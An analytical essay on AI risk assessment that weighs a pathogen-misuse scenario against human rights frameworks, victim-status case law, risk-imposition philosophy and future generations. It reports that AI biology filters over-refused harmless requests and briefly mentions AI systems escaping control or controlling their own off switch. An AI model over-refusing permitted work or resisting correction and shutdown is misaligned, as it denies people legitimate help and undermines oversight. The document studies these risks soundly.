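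They recommend looking more than a year ahead where the stakes are high, and planning for events that should trigger a new assessment. Their examples include a safeguard that turns out not to work and a capability that arrives earlier than expected.

In the part on human rights, Barrett and colleagues apply the due diligence cycle of the UN Guiding Principles to AI and suggest questions about particular rights. For the right to life, the assessor considers how the system's "algorithmic decisions" could affect life and personal security. The model in the pathogen case makes no such decision. A developer who took the wording literally could identify the weapon as a possible misuse earlier in the guide but omit it under the right to life.

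The guide therefore puts the two assessments side by side without quite joining them. Developers could easily fix this by asking the questions about rights for every misuse scenario. The two approaches also conflict over disclosure, which is harder to resolve. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should communicate how it deals with its human rights impacts, but Barrett and colleagues advise developers to leave out details of misuse that could help an adversary. Withholding such details is sensible for a pathogen, and Anthropic likewise redacts parts of its risk report. But the people at risk then have to trust an assessment they cannot fully check.

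The Berkeley team later produced a separate guide for general-purpose models, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update and names all four people who wrote the 2022 guidance among the update's eight authors. The profile supplements NIST's framework and a similar international standard, and the team also intends it to help developers comply with the EU AI Act.

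The profile keeps the combined approach and aims to limit harm to individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. Its first example of a large-scale risk is manipulating people with AI-generated false information, which could infringe individual rights and damage a whole society. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published by Tech Policy Press, members of the team call for standards that are both "rights-respecting and safety-related", with criteria for unacceptable risk. They want governments to make such standards mandatory and give regulators enough power to enforce them. Without that, a developer may use only the profile's capability tests or ignore the profile entirely.

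### What each assessment misses alone

When a company assesses only the hazard, it can overlook what its safeguards do to people. A filter on biology questions affects the users whose requests it refuses, so an assessor can examine it with the ordinary units of a rights assessment. The relevant rights include access to information, the right to benefit from scientific progress (article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights), and privacy, since the filter has to process what people write.

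Safeguards can considerably burden ordinary users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they were catching too many harmless requests. The company still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. For every 1,000 requests the original filter refused, the new one would refuse about 150. If most of the other 850 were harmless, the original filter had mostly been stopping people who posed no danger.

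Some of the remaining blocks also affect legitimate researchers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) explains that organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the safeguards impede their biological research. A large university can probably do this more easily than an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country. A rights assessor could check who applies, whom Anthropic turns down, and whether the refusals fall mainly on certain countries or kinds of institution. Anthropic could then correct an unfair process without weakening the block on weapons.

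A capability threshold also doesn't account for who would be harmed. The test for CB-1 is the same whether a disease would mainly kill rich people with good hospitals or poor people without them. That is reasonable when a company is deciding whether the model is dangerous, but less so when a government uses the result to decide where to store medicines or which languages to issue warnings in.

The choice of thresholds can also affect priorities. Anthropic reports that in longer test conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on requests about surveillance and influence operations. Biological weapons have a formal threshold with safeguards attached, but the summary of the system card mentions no such threshold for surveillance, the harm rights advocates would probably notice first.

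Rights organisations that stay out of work on catastrophe take a different risk, because the institutions they leave it to may fail. Dawes, a human rights scholar, describes a 2021 UN arms control conference in Geneva where Russia, the United States, India and Israel stopped negotiations on autonomous weapons before they could begin. Human Rights Watch and other humanitarian organisations had campaigned on the issue for years, and thirty countries had called for a ban. Dawes concludes that existing institutions are not ready for dangers of this kind. His example shows that pressure from rights groups may not be enough, but it gives little reason to think that governments would have done better without it.

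A developer can keep separate teams for the two assessments and still have them exchange findings. The capability testers could give the rights assessor their misuse scenarios to examine under the right to life. She could also review their filters before launch to find out which users would lose access. This exchange would not require the virologist to become an expert on discrimination or the rights assessor to run a laboratory trial.

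## Who is affected when the risk falls on everyone

A rights assessor who receives a misuse scenario from the capability testers still has to say whom it affects. The pathogen scenario affects everyone, but the added risk to each person may be tiny. Suppose the model adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of an epidemic that kills all 8 billion people. Any one person could fairly say that this affects her, and a sceptic could fairly reply that she accepts larger risks from traffic every year. Human rights bodies and philosophers have considered whether someone in her position has a complaint of her own.

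### Nuclear risk and the victim requirement

A person can complain to an international human rights body only as a "victim", someone whom the state's conduct affects personally. Believing that a law or policy is wrong is not enough. These bodies do not accept an *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring on behalf of the public. In the 1990s, three complaints about nuclear weapons failed because of the victim requirement.

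In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint by 6,588 Dutch citizens who argued that a missile base near Woensdrecht had made them a target and so exposed them to a real risk of death. Their government had agreed in 1984 to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles there if arms control talks failed, and builders finished the base in November 1987. The following month the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that made the missiles unnecessary, and they never arrived.

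The government replied that a decision nobody carries out cannot violate a right, and that the complaint was an *actio popularis*. The Committee rejected the second argument because any number of people may complain together if each of them is a victim. But each had to show that the state had already impaired their enjoyment of the right to life or was about to, and that the violation was "specific to each of them". The Committee found that they had not shown this. It reached the same conclusion about other nuclear weapons covered by the complaint, which were in the Netherlands at the time, so the missiles' absence cannot fully explain the result.

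Their lawyer had warned that turning people away because many others shared their complaint would make the Covenant meaningless for large-scale violations. The Committee did not turn them away for that reason, but it did not count their numbers in their favour either. Under its approach, 6,588 people who each face a small risk are treated the same as one person who does.

In June 1995, France announced underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Two residents of Tahiti complained to the Committee in *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996). They feared cancer, contaminated fish and damage to the rock of the atolls, and they wanted France to wait until an independent commission had found the tests safe. The Committee declined to request a delay, and France completed six tests before the case ended.

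This time the Committee described the test a little more generously, saying that a "real threat" of harm could be enough, but it found that the two residents had not substantiated one. They had also argued that further cracks in the atolls would make a catastrophic accident more likely. The Committee said that scientists disagreed strongly about this and that it could not tell who was right. It rejected the complaint, then repeated its 1984 warning about nuclear weapons. The rejection and the warning are compatible because a weapon can threaten everyone without giving any one person a case under the Committee's rules.

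Nineteen residents of French Polynesia challenged the same tests before the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened complaints for the European Court. *Noel Narvii Tauira und 18 Andere c. Frankreich* (Kley-Struller, 1997) translates the Commission's reasons and comments on them. The Commission accepted that the risk of a future violation can make someone a victim in exceptional cases, such as deportation to a country where she would face inhuman treatment. But an applicant must have convincing evidence that the violation is likely to happen to her personally. European Sources Online quotes the Commission's view that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not sufficient proof.

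According to the Commission, the complainants could not rely on the inherent risks of nuclear energy, because many human activities create risks. They had to argue in detail that poor precautions had made harm so probable that the risk itself amounted to a violation, and the consequences could not be too remote. Some had worked on Mururoa, one of the test atolls, and some were ill, but they supplied very little medical evidence. Others lived more than 1,000 kilometres away and feared contamination only through migrating fish. Kley-Struller blames the weak evidence more than the law for the outcome, and thinks that nuclear tests in the region could in principle violate the Convention.

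A member of the public in the pathogen case would probably fail these tests. Her personal risk is small, experts dispute it, and she may live on another continent from the developer. Even the power station's neighbours lost in *Balmer-Schafroth et autres c. Suisse* (1997), where the European Court found, by 12 votes to 8, that the link between their right and the government's decision was too tenuous and remote.

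A human rights body may understandably decline to settle a scientific dispute, but the people exposed continue to bear the risk when it does. Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses a later report that found systematic underestimation of the health risks of nuclear fallout and a lack of transparency about them. This suggests that people exposed to a hazard may lack evidence because the authorities have not shared it, though it does not prove that the 1995 tests injured the complainants.

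### KlimaSeniorinnen and the association

Climate change also affects nearly everyone, but the evidence about it is much better. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Switzerland was doing too little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The complainants were four women born between 1931 and 1942 and an association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73. All four women had medical certificates. One had collapsed from the heat in a doctor's waiting room, and another's doctor thought it highly probable that her worsening condition was correlated with heatwaves caused by climate change.

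The Court accepted that "everyone may be, one way or another and to some degree, directly affected" by climate change, and treated this as a reason for caution about individual complaints. If being affected were enough, anyone could sue, and the exclusion of the *actio popularis* would have little meaning. The Court therefore required an individual to show that she was intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and that she had a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm were absent or inadequate. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that the harm to the four women did not reach the required intensity.

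The association's complaint succeeded, although its members' own complaints had failed. The Court considered criteria such as the association's non-profit character, purpose, membership and governance, which Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* describes as mostly formal. According to the Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the judges found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and unanimously that it had violated the right of access to a court. Among other failures, Switzerland had not set a national limit on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

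An association can complain about a danger to its members even when the members cannot. This suits a risk that many people share, because the association can present the whole problem without asking a court to decide each member's share of it. The Court also relaxed its approach to causation. A state cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, and it is enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm. In the pathogen case, this would help an association answer a government's argument that the attacker could have used a foreign model anyway.

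The comparison is limited because the Court designed these rules for climate change, which was already killing people, especially in vulnerable groups. The Court also relied on findings by the UN's climate panel that Switzerland did not dispute, and no findings about catastrophic AI hazards are as widely accepted. A campaign group could adopt the association's structure, but it would still need evidence that the risk was serious enough to trigger the state's duties.

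These rules govern who may bring a complaint. Courts limit complaints for reasons that don't apply to companies, since a company can examine a danger before it becomes imminent and without deciding a dispute about national policy. An assessor who excludes the public because no individual could sue would be misusing the victim requirement.

### Whether a small risk wrongs anyone

In *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), which PhilArchive summarises, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff survey philosophers' answers to whether imposing a risk on someone wrongs her even if no harm results. The central difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis, is that a right against every risk would forbid virtually all activity, because almost anything people do puts somebody at some risk. An alternative is to permit any activity whose total benefits are large enough, but this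 could allow a company to put a few people in great danger for the convenience of many.

Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* begins with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would still say that the man violated the stranger's rights. One explanation, which *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) examines, is that the risk is itself a harm. Another is that people have a right against such risks as well as a right against harm. Both explanations make it hard to say why someone may make toast, which also creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour.

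A common response is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses this as one of two ways out of the problem. The Commission reasoned similarly in the Polynesian case, where it required a high probability of harm before a risk could count as a violation.

One of the two problems Smith finds with thresholds is that even a tiny risk can seem to violate someone's rights. If the man playing Russian roulette on a stranger chose at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers with one bullet among them, the risk to the stranger would be one in 600,000, yet people would still think he had violated the stranger's rights.

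Smith's second example, which he takes from the philosopher McCarthy, is about pollution. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, he violates the neighbour's right in the first case and nobody's in the second. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that he harms at least one person downstream is

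1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

(Smith gives 64). With a threshold, a polluter can therefore avoid violating anyone's rights by spreading the danger more widely. The result also depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A one-in-a-million risk each year adds up to about one in 12,500 over 80 years, so the yearly risk falls below a threshold of one in 100,000 but the lifetime risk exceeds it.

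McCarthy concludes that people have a right against every risk, however small, but that good enough reasons can justify infringing it. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million people's rights, and making toast infringes the neighbour's. The toast example is harder to accept, because a right that someone's wish for toast can override does not seem worth much. McCarthy thinks intentions explain why Russian roulette is worse. Smith replies that a man who played it only because somebody had offered him toast would be hardly any better.

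Smith's solution is to judge some risks by both the probability of the harm and how normal it would be. Roughly, it is normal for a revolver to fire, but a toaster that burns down a house has malfunctioned. The pathogen case is hard to classify because a developer with millions of users should expect somebody to attempt misuse, but an attempt that leads to an epidemic would be far from normal.

McCarthy's view is the most useful of these for an assessor, even if it makes rights seem trivial in the case of toast. She could record that releasing a dangerous model infringes everyone's right against risk, then require the developer to justify the release. With a threshold, the developer would only have to show that each person's risk was small. Steigleder also argues, in *Risk and Rights*, that imposing a merely possible harm on people can infringe their rights.

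### One person's risk and 8,000 expected deaths

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 a year.

Suppose a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die. Now suppose instead that each person faces a separate one-in-a-million risk each year, perhaps from a common household product. The individual risk and expected deaths are the same, but about 8,000 people would die every year. An assessor who looks only at individual risk, or only at expected deaths, cannot distinguish the dangerous product from the threat to the whole species.

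In the river argument, spreading the chemical among a million people made it likely that somebody would suffer, because the risks were independent. But if a single event would kill everyone and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the chance that somebody dies is also only one in a million. A critic of thresholds therefore needs another reason to object to that risk, such as the number of people who would die together.

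Philosophers also disagree about how to compare identified victims, who are known in advance, with statistical victims, whose deaths are predictable but whose identities are not. Johann Frick discusses this contrast in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, so adding up gains and losses across people is not enough to justify it.

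Suppose a miner is trapped by gas. The mine's managers can leave him to die, or they can release the gas over a town where a million people would each face a separate one-in-100,000 risk of death. On an *ex ante* view, which considers people's prospects before the event, the miner has the strongest complaint because he faces certain death and each townsperson faces only a small risk. On this view, the managers should release the gas, even though they can expect ten deaths in the town. On an *ex post* view, which considers how people actually fare, each person who dies in the town has as strong a complaint as the miner.

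In the pathogen case, all the victims are statistical before the attack. A developer taking the *ex ante* view could tell each person that its model adds one in a million to her yearly risk of death, but that better medicine from the same model reduces that risk by two in a million. If this were true for everyone, each person would have reason to accept the release, even though it might kill them all. On the *ex post* view, the developer would also have to answer the complaint each person would have if the epidemic happened. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the *ex post* view is still tenable, but acknowledges that it appears to prohibit many valuable activities. Anyone who adopts it must find another solution to this problem of paralysis.

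A regulator can count both kinds of risk without settling this dispute. In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, set out separate criteria for individual risk and for societal risk, meaning the risk that one event will kill many people. The table shows, with invented figures, how two such limits could work together.

| Hazard | Yearly risk to each exposed person | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance of one event killing at least 1,000 |
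|---|---|---|---|
| An epidemic that kills all 8 billion people | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A household product that kills people separately | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | None |
| A faulty boiler next to ten neighbours | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | None |

Suppose the regulator limits individual risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million. The boiler fails the individual test, although it would kill only one neighbour a century on average. The epidemic easily passes that test, but its probability is ten times the second limit. The household product passes both tests but kills 8,000 people a year, so the regulator would also have to look at total deaths.

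A rights assessor could borrow this approach. She would keep the individual test, which protects a few people from bearing a very high risk for everyone else's benefit, and add a societal test that does not require identifying a victim. She would still need a probability estimate, which is the hardest part in the pathogen case.

### What an assessor loses by writing "everyone"

"Everyone" can serve as an affected group. It refers to actual people, each with a right to life, and it is often the correct answer for a hazard that can cross borders. But when the group is everyone, the assessor can no longer do some of the things that make a rights assessment useful.

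The most obvious loss when everybody is in one group is that the assessor can't compare groups. In the welfare case, she discovered a possible problem of equal treatment by comparing the error rates for foreign residents and citizens. Such comparisons would still matter in most catastrophes, which would not affect people equally. Suppose an engineered epidemic infects one person in ten everywhere. Among the 6 billion people who can get hospital care, it kills 1 per cent of those infected, or 6 million. Among the 2 billion who cannot, it kills 5 per cent, or 10 million. An assessor who considered only the whole population would report a death rate of 0.2 per cent and miss that more than three fifths of the deaths were among a quarter of the people.

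The assessor can recover some of this by dividing the group again by people's ability to survive the disaster, since exposure alone may not separate them. In the agent case, a power cut would inconvenience many households and could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. The Swiss case began similarly, with older women who argued that a danger to everyone was worse for them. But the assessor has to look for these groups deliberately, because describing those affected as "everyone" doesn't identify them.

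Consultation is harder to recover, because nobody can interview 8 billion people. A sample of them could still say whether they accept the risk in return for what the model offers, and whether a warning or a medicine would reach them in time. An association could speak for them, as one did in Switzerland, but the Swiss association had a defined membership and could collect its members' accounts of heatwaves. An organisation claiming to represent all of humanity would find it much harder to show that anybody had chosen it.

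Extinction would not kill people unequally, since it would leave no survivors to compare with the dead. People could still differ in how much they gained from the risk and whether they had any say in it. Someone without internet access bears the danger of a powerful model but may get little from it, so the developer's argument that better medicine justifies the risk might hold for a paying customer but not for her. The residents of French Polynesia also complained of unequal treatment. According to European Sources Online, they claimed that France had chosen Mururoa for its nuclear tests purely because the French public found the site more acceptable. An assessor could investigate that claim even if the risk to each resident was as small as the French government maintained.

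## Whether future generations can be counted as affected

An assessor who lists "everyone" as the affected group usually means everyone alive, but an AI catastrophe could also harm people not yet born. An engineered pathogen might keep circulating for centuries, and after a lasting loss of control over AI, people born in 2150 might have no way to correct the systems that run their society. Philosophers disagree about whether a decision today can wrong someone who does not yet exist, and lawyers disagree about whether such a person has rights.

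Whether future generations can be counted as affected depends on which people the assessor has in mind. A five-year-old who will die at 45 in an epidemic is alive now, so an assessor can count her without any theory about the unborn. Many of today's children will still be alive in 70 years, so some of the harm that looks remote would fall on people who already have rights. Other people, such as a baby due next month, do not exist yet but will exist whatever the developer does. A third group will exist only if humanity survives. If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2060, nobody would be born afterwards.

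### The non-identity problem

Which people will exist in the future depends largely on what people do now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

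In one of Parfit's cases, a community chooses between two energy policies. The risky one raises the standard of living somewhat for a century but involves burying nuclear waste where an earthquake could eventually release it. The community chooses the risky policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about the age of 40.

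Suppose the radiation killed a woman who had a good life until then. It harmed her, because without the leak she would have lived longer. But the choice of policy did not make her worse off. Under the safe policy, her ancestors would have met other people or had children at other times, and she would never have existed. The same is true of everyone else the radiation killed. If an act can wrong only people it makes worse off, the community wronged none of them, although most people would say it did something seriously wrong.

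A developer could make the same argument about a general-purpose model. Millions of people use it, and using it slightly affects when they move, marry and have children. If someone uses the model to make a pathogen that is still killing people in 2200, the developer could say that the victims owe their existence to the release.

### Rights, generations and duties

One answer to Parfit is that an act can violate a person's rights without making her worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still violated his right to equal treatment. In the same way, the woman in Parfit's case has a right to life once she exists, and the community did not need to know who she would be to violate that right by burying something that could kill her.

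Parfit answered this reply by suggesting that such a person might waive her right, because she would be glad to be alive. She might, but a company normally needs actual consent, and it cannot assume that everyone its product kills would have given it.

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss avoided the question of identity by giving rights to each generation as a group, whichever individuals turn out to belong to it. Her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) argues that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones, and should pass on a comparable range of natural and cultural resources, in no worse condition, while giving its own members fair access to them. This approach works well for things a whole generation shares, such as a forest or a stable climate, but less well for Parfit's earthquake, because a generation could inherit a rich and healthy planet overall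 and still lose thousands of people to the radiation.

A duty can also exist without anyone holding a matching right. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the worse outcome is the one in which those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The community can then have a reason to choose the safe policy even if choosing otherwise would not wrong the woman. But if a rights assessor relies on this answer alone, nobody could claim a remedy for breach of the duty, and a company could more easily argue that the benefits of its product outweigh it.

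Woodward's answer is the easiest to use, because an assessor only has to expect that people will be living in a place and that the hazard could kill them. Brown Weiss's group rights are more useful for institutions, such as courts that can still control the systems a government relies on, because a generation also inherits institutions as a group.

### The extinction gap

These answers are less useful if nobody comes to exist. If the pathogen kills everyone, there is no later person to lose her life or her freedom, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists could have had a right to be born. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that living people should respect the interests future people will have, accepted this consequence. He thought that if everyone alive freely decided to have no more children, the end of humanity would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights.

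An engineered epidemic differs from Feinberg's case because it kills people who have not agreed to die. If it killed everyone, it would violate the right to life of 8 billion people, which is more than enough to condemn it. But it is hard to explain through a rights assessment why killing everyone would be so much worse than killing almost everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would also kill the remaining 80 million. An assessor who counts only violations of living people's rights would find the second war about 1 per cent worse than the first. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity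 might continue for a very long time.

Parfit's judgement relies on impersonal value, which is value that does not depend on being good for any particular person. Someone who rejects impersonal value has to explain why extinction is bad through its effects on people now alive, which go beyond their deaths. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do, from cancer research to bringing up children, would seem less worthwhile if they knew that humanity would soon end. Living people therefore have a stake in others surviving them. This strengthens their complaint, but probably not enough to account for the difference Parfit saw.

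Counting future generations can greatly change an assessment. The one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing everyone came to 8,000 expected deaths a year. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births continued at that rate for 1,000 years, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives, and the same risk would mean 130,000 expected lives that never begin. Human rights practice gives no guidance on whether an assessor should add the two figures. If she did, the total would be about 17 times the expected deaths alone, and choosing a longer period would make it larger still.

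The gap is narrower than the term "existential risk" might suggest. Druzin and colleagues use Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. A society that has permanently lost control of its AI systems might fit the second part even if people continue to be born into it. Those people could have rights, so an assessor could count them just as they could count the victims of Parfit's earthquake.

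### Courts that relied on the living

International bodies have had opportunities to decide whether unborn people hold rights, but have usually decided the cases on other grounds. In *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982), a resident of Port Hope, Ontario, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about some 200,000 tons of radioactive waste near people's homes. She acted for herself, 129 residents who had authorised her, and the town's "present and future generations". The Committee said the case raised serious issues about the duty to protect life, but rejected it because the residents had not yet used the remedies available in Canada.

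The Committee did not decide whether anyone can complain on behalf of future generations. It treated the complainant's mention of them as an expression of concern that put the importance of the matter into perspective. Living residents could bring the complaint whether or not future generations counted.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in its climate order of March 2021, but it also relied on people now living. Young complainants had challenged a law that set emission limits only up to 2030. The Court found that the law allowed such high emissions before then that the country might need drastic cuts afterwards. Because almost every activity still caused emissions, those cuts could severely restrict the complainants' freedom later in their lives. The Court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would be reduced after 2030.

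The Court said expressly that unborn people and future generations do not yet hold fundamental rights. The state still has a duty to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, even though no individual has a matching right. In practice, a court can protect unborn people by protecting the young, as long as their interests are similar.

A young person could try a similar argument about loss of control. She might say that if a government now lets hospitals and power companies depend on AI systems that nobody can reliably correct, it will later have to choose between accepting the danger and imposing harsh emergency restrictions. Her argument would be harder to support because nobody can yet say how much dependence on AI is too much, whereas the German court could use estimates of how much carbon the country could still emit.

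The International Court of Justice considered future generations in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked about states' obligations towards present and future generations, and about the legal consequences for states that significantly harm the climate. The Court treated intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, as a guide to interpreting other rules of law. It described present generations as trustees, much as Brown Weiss had, but did not hold that unborn people have rights they can enforce. The opinion has considerable authority but is not binding, and it concerns the climate, not AI. A lawyer could use it to argue that a state should consider long-term effects in carrying out its duty to protect life from AI hazards, but would first have to establish that duty on other grounds.

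### The experts' principles and the states' declaration

In *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, human rights experts Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) make the bolder claim that future generations are legally entitled to all human rights, both as individuals and as groups. Their main legal argument is that no human rights treaty limits rights to people alive now. That is true, but the lack of such a limit could equally mean that the governments that wrote the treaties never considered future generations.

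Fifty-eight experts endorsed the Maastricht Principles in a personal capacity, including a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and two members of the Human Rights Committee. No state has to follow them. Liebenberg and her co-drafters say the Principles partly clarify existing law and partly develop it, but they did not mark in the text which principles do which. They left the supporting sources to a commentary of about 250 pages, *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025).

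Several of the principles apply fairly directly to catastrophic AI hazards. Liebenberg and colleagues say a state commits a violation if it develops or uses biological weapons, or AI systems that threaten future generations' full enjoyment of their rights. A state also commits a violation, they say, if it fails to protect future generations from biological risks or fails to regulate research that poses a substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk to them. In the pathogen case, a state could be responsible even though a private user made the weapon.

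Future generations are harder to count as victims when a disaster is unlikely. A state must refrain from conduct that creates a "substantial risk" of violations, and future generations count as victims only if they face such a risk. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster may not be substantial, however many people the disaster could kill. The principle on prevention is more helpful, because it requires only reasonable grounds for concern. Liebenberg and colleagues also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the dangerous activity, and make that burden heavier as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to remedy. Under this rule, a company that wanted to release a powerful model would have to show that it was safe enough, which international law does not generally require now.

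The drafters define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". This avoids giving rights to every person who could possibly be born, but it reproduces the extinction gap. If the pathogen kills everyone, no future generation will exist to have rights, and if it does not, extinction will not have harmed any future generation. A state could still breach the separate duty to protect the Earth's natural and cultural heritage, since the drafters call for strong precaution where conduct threatens the planet's ability to sustain human life. But an engineered disease might kill everyone and leave the planet habitable.

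Suárez Franco and Liebenberg presented the Principles as relevant to the reform of the United Nations. AI was one of the concerns behind this work, and OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* lists rapid AI development with climate change and war among the threats to humanity's future. Governments were later more cautious. In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), heads of state promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations but did not say that those generations hold rights.

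The drafts suggest that governments chose their words carefully. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), from March, referred to "our obligations to future generations". By the United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), this had become "our pledge", and the final text kept the word "pledge". A pledge is easier for a government to accept because it sounds less like a legal duty. The Declaration is part of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a non-binding resolution that member states adopted without a vote.

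In the Declaration, governments did promise to promote forward-looking impact assessments based on evidence, to develop stronger analyses of future risks, and to manage the risks of new technologies. The General Assembly will review progress during its eighty-third session, which begins in September 2028. A government that wanted to assess the long-term dangers of AI could cite the Declaration in support, but citizens could not use it to force their government to make such an assessment.

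### What AI assessments ask

In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe tells assessors to consider cumulative effects on "present and future potentially affected persons" when estimating the scope of a harm. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires less, since its form has no question about how long the effects could last or whether they could reach people not yet born.

But the Council's phrase is ambiguous. A "future affected person" could be someone born in 2100, or an adult who applies for a visa next year. The Council never mentions future generations, and its long-term example is a migration agency that sorts visa and citizenship applications. Wrongly refusing someone citizenship could affect people not yet born, since a child may grow up without a nationality her mother should have been able to pass on, but the assessor can trace that harm through a known applicant. The example gives the assessor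 little help with a harm that could reach people anywhere in the world 100 years from now.

HUDERIA's test of reversibility raises the non-identity problem because it compares a person's situation with the one she was in before the harm. Someone born 50 years after a loss of control did not exist before it, so an assessor who applied the test literally might conclude that there is nothing to restore. The assessor would do better to compare the person's situation with what her rights entitle her to, such as a government that she can vote out and that can switch off the systems it uses.

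Leslie and colleagues were more explicit about future generations in their earlier proposal for HUDERIA. Their questionnaire offered five answers about how long a system's effects could last, from less than a year to "over lifetimes and across future generations (over 60 years)". Anything longer than ten years counted as a major risk factor. If the effects could last more than 60 years and reach more than 100,000 people, they recommended the oversight board and the full assessment without requiring the assessor to rate a harm as "possible".

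Fixed answers make it harder for a developer to overlook the distant future, but they also encourage guessing. Nobody knows what a model released in 2026 will have done by 2090. It is more useful for the developer to consider whether people in 2090 could still undo the model's effects. A bad chatbot will be long gone by then, but a released pathogen or an AI system that controls its own off switch might not be. The developer can investigate those possibilities now without predicting the rest of the century.

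Liebenberg and colleagues propose that states require human rights and environmental impact assessments that explicitly include future generations, and that companies' human rights due diligence cover them too. Assessors could easily adapt an existing questionnaire by replacing "future affected persons" with separate questions about people now alive and people not yet born. People who would never exist because of extinction would need a further entry, outside the list of rights holders, where the assessor could record the loss without implying that someone had a claim.

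### Later lives and discounting

Once an assessor has included later people, she still has to decide how much weight to give them. Economists often discount future effects, which means giving them less weight the later they occur. At a yearly rate r, an effect t years away has the weight

1 / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a million deaths in 200 years' time count as about 2,700 deaths today. Discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it and later generations may be richer. Neither reason makes a death in 2226 less serious than a death today.

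Liebenberg and colleagues consider it discrimination to value future lives and rights less than present ones, including by discounting the effects of present conduct on them. An assessor can accept this and still allow for uncertainty, because weighting deaths by their probability does not treat the victims as less important. If a stored pathogen has a one-in-ten chance of ever escaping, for example, she may count a tenth of the deaths that an escape would cause.

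If an assessor gave later lives full weight and simply added everyone up, the interests of all the people who might live over the next 10,000 years could outweigh almost anything she owed to people today. Rights advocates have a similar objection to work on existential risk. Under the Principles, states must place reasonable restrictions on activities that undermine future generations' rights, but these restrictions must not impair or nullify the rights of people now living. A government could therefore ban a dangerous model to protect people in the next century, but it could not justify putting everyone under surveillance by citing the number of future people.

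### Who may speak for the unborn

People who are not yet born cannot answer a questionnaire, attend a hearing or object when someone misrepresents them, so Liebenberg and colleagues propose that others represent them. Their suggestions include ombudspersons, guardians, trustees, commissioners and reserved seats in parliament, with independence from government and access to information. They also want to give children and young people a special role, because the young are closest in time to future generations. At the international level, the UN Secretary-General has proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but heads of state only noted the proposal in the 2024 Declaration.

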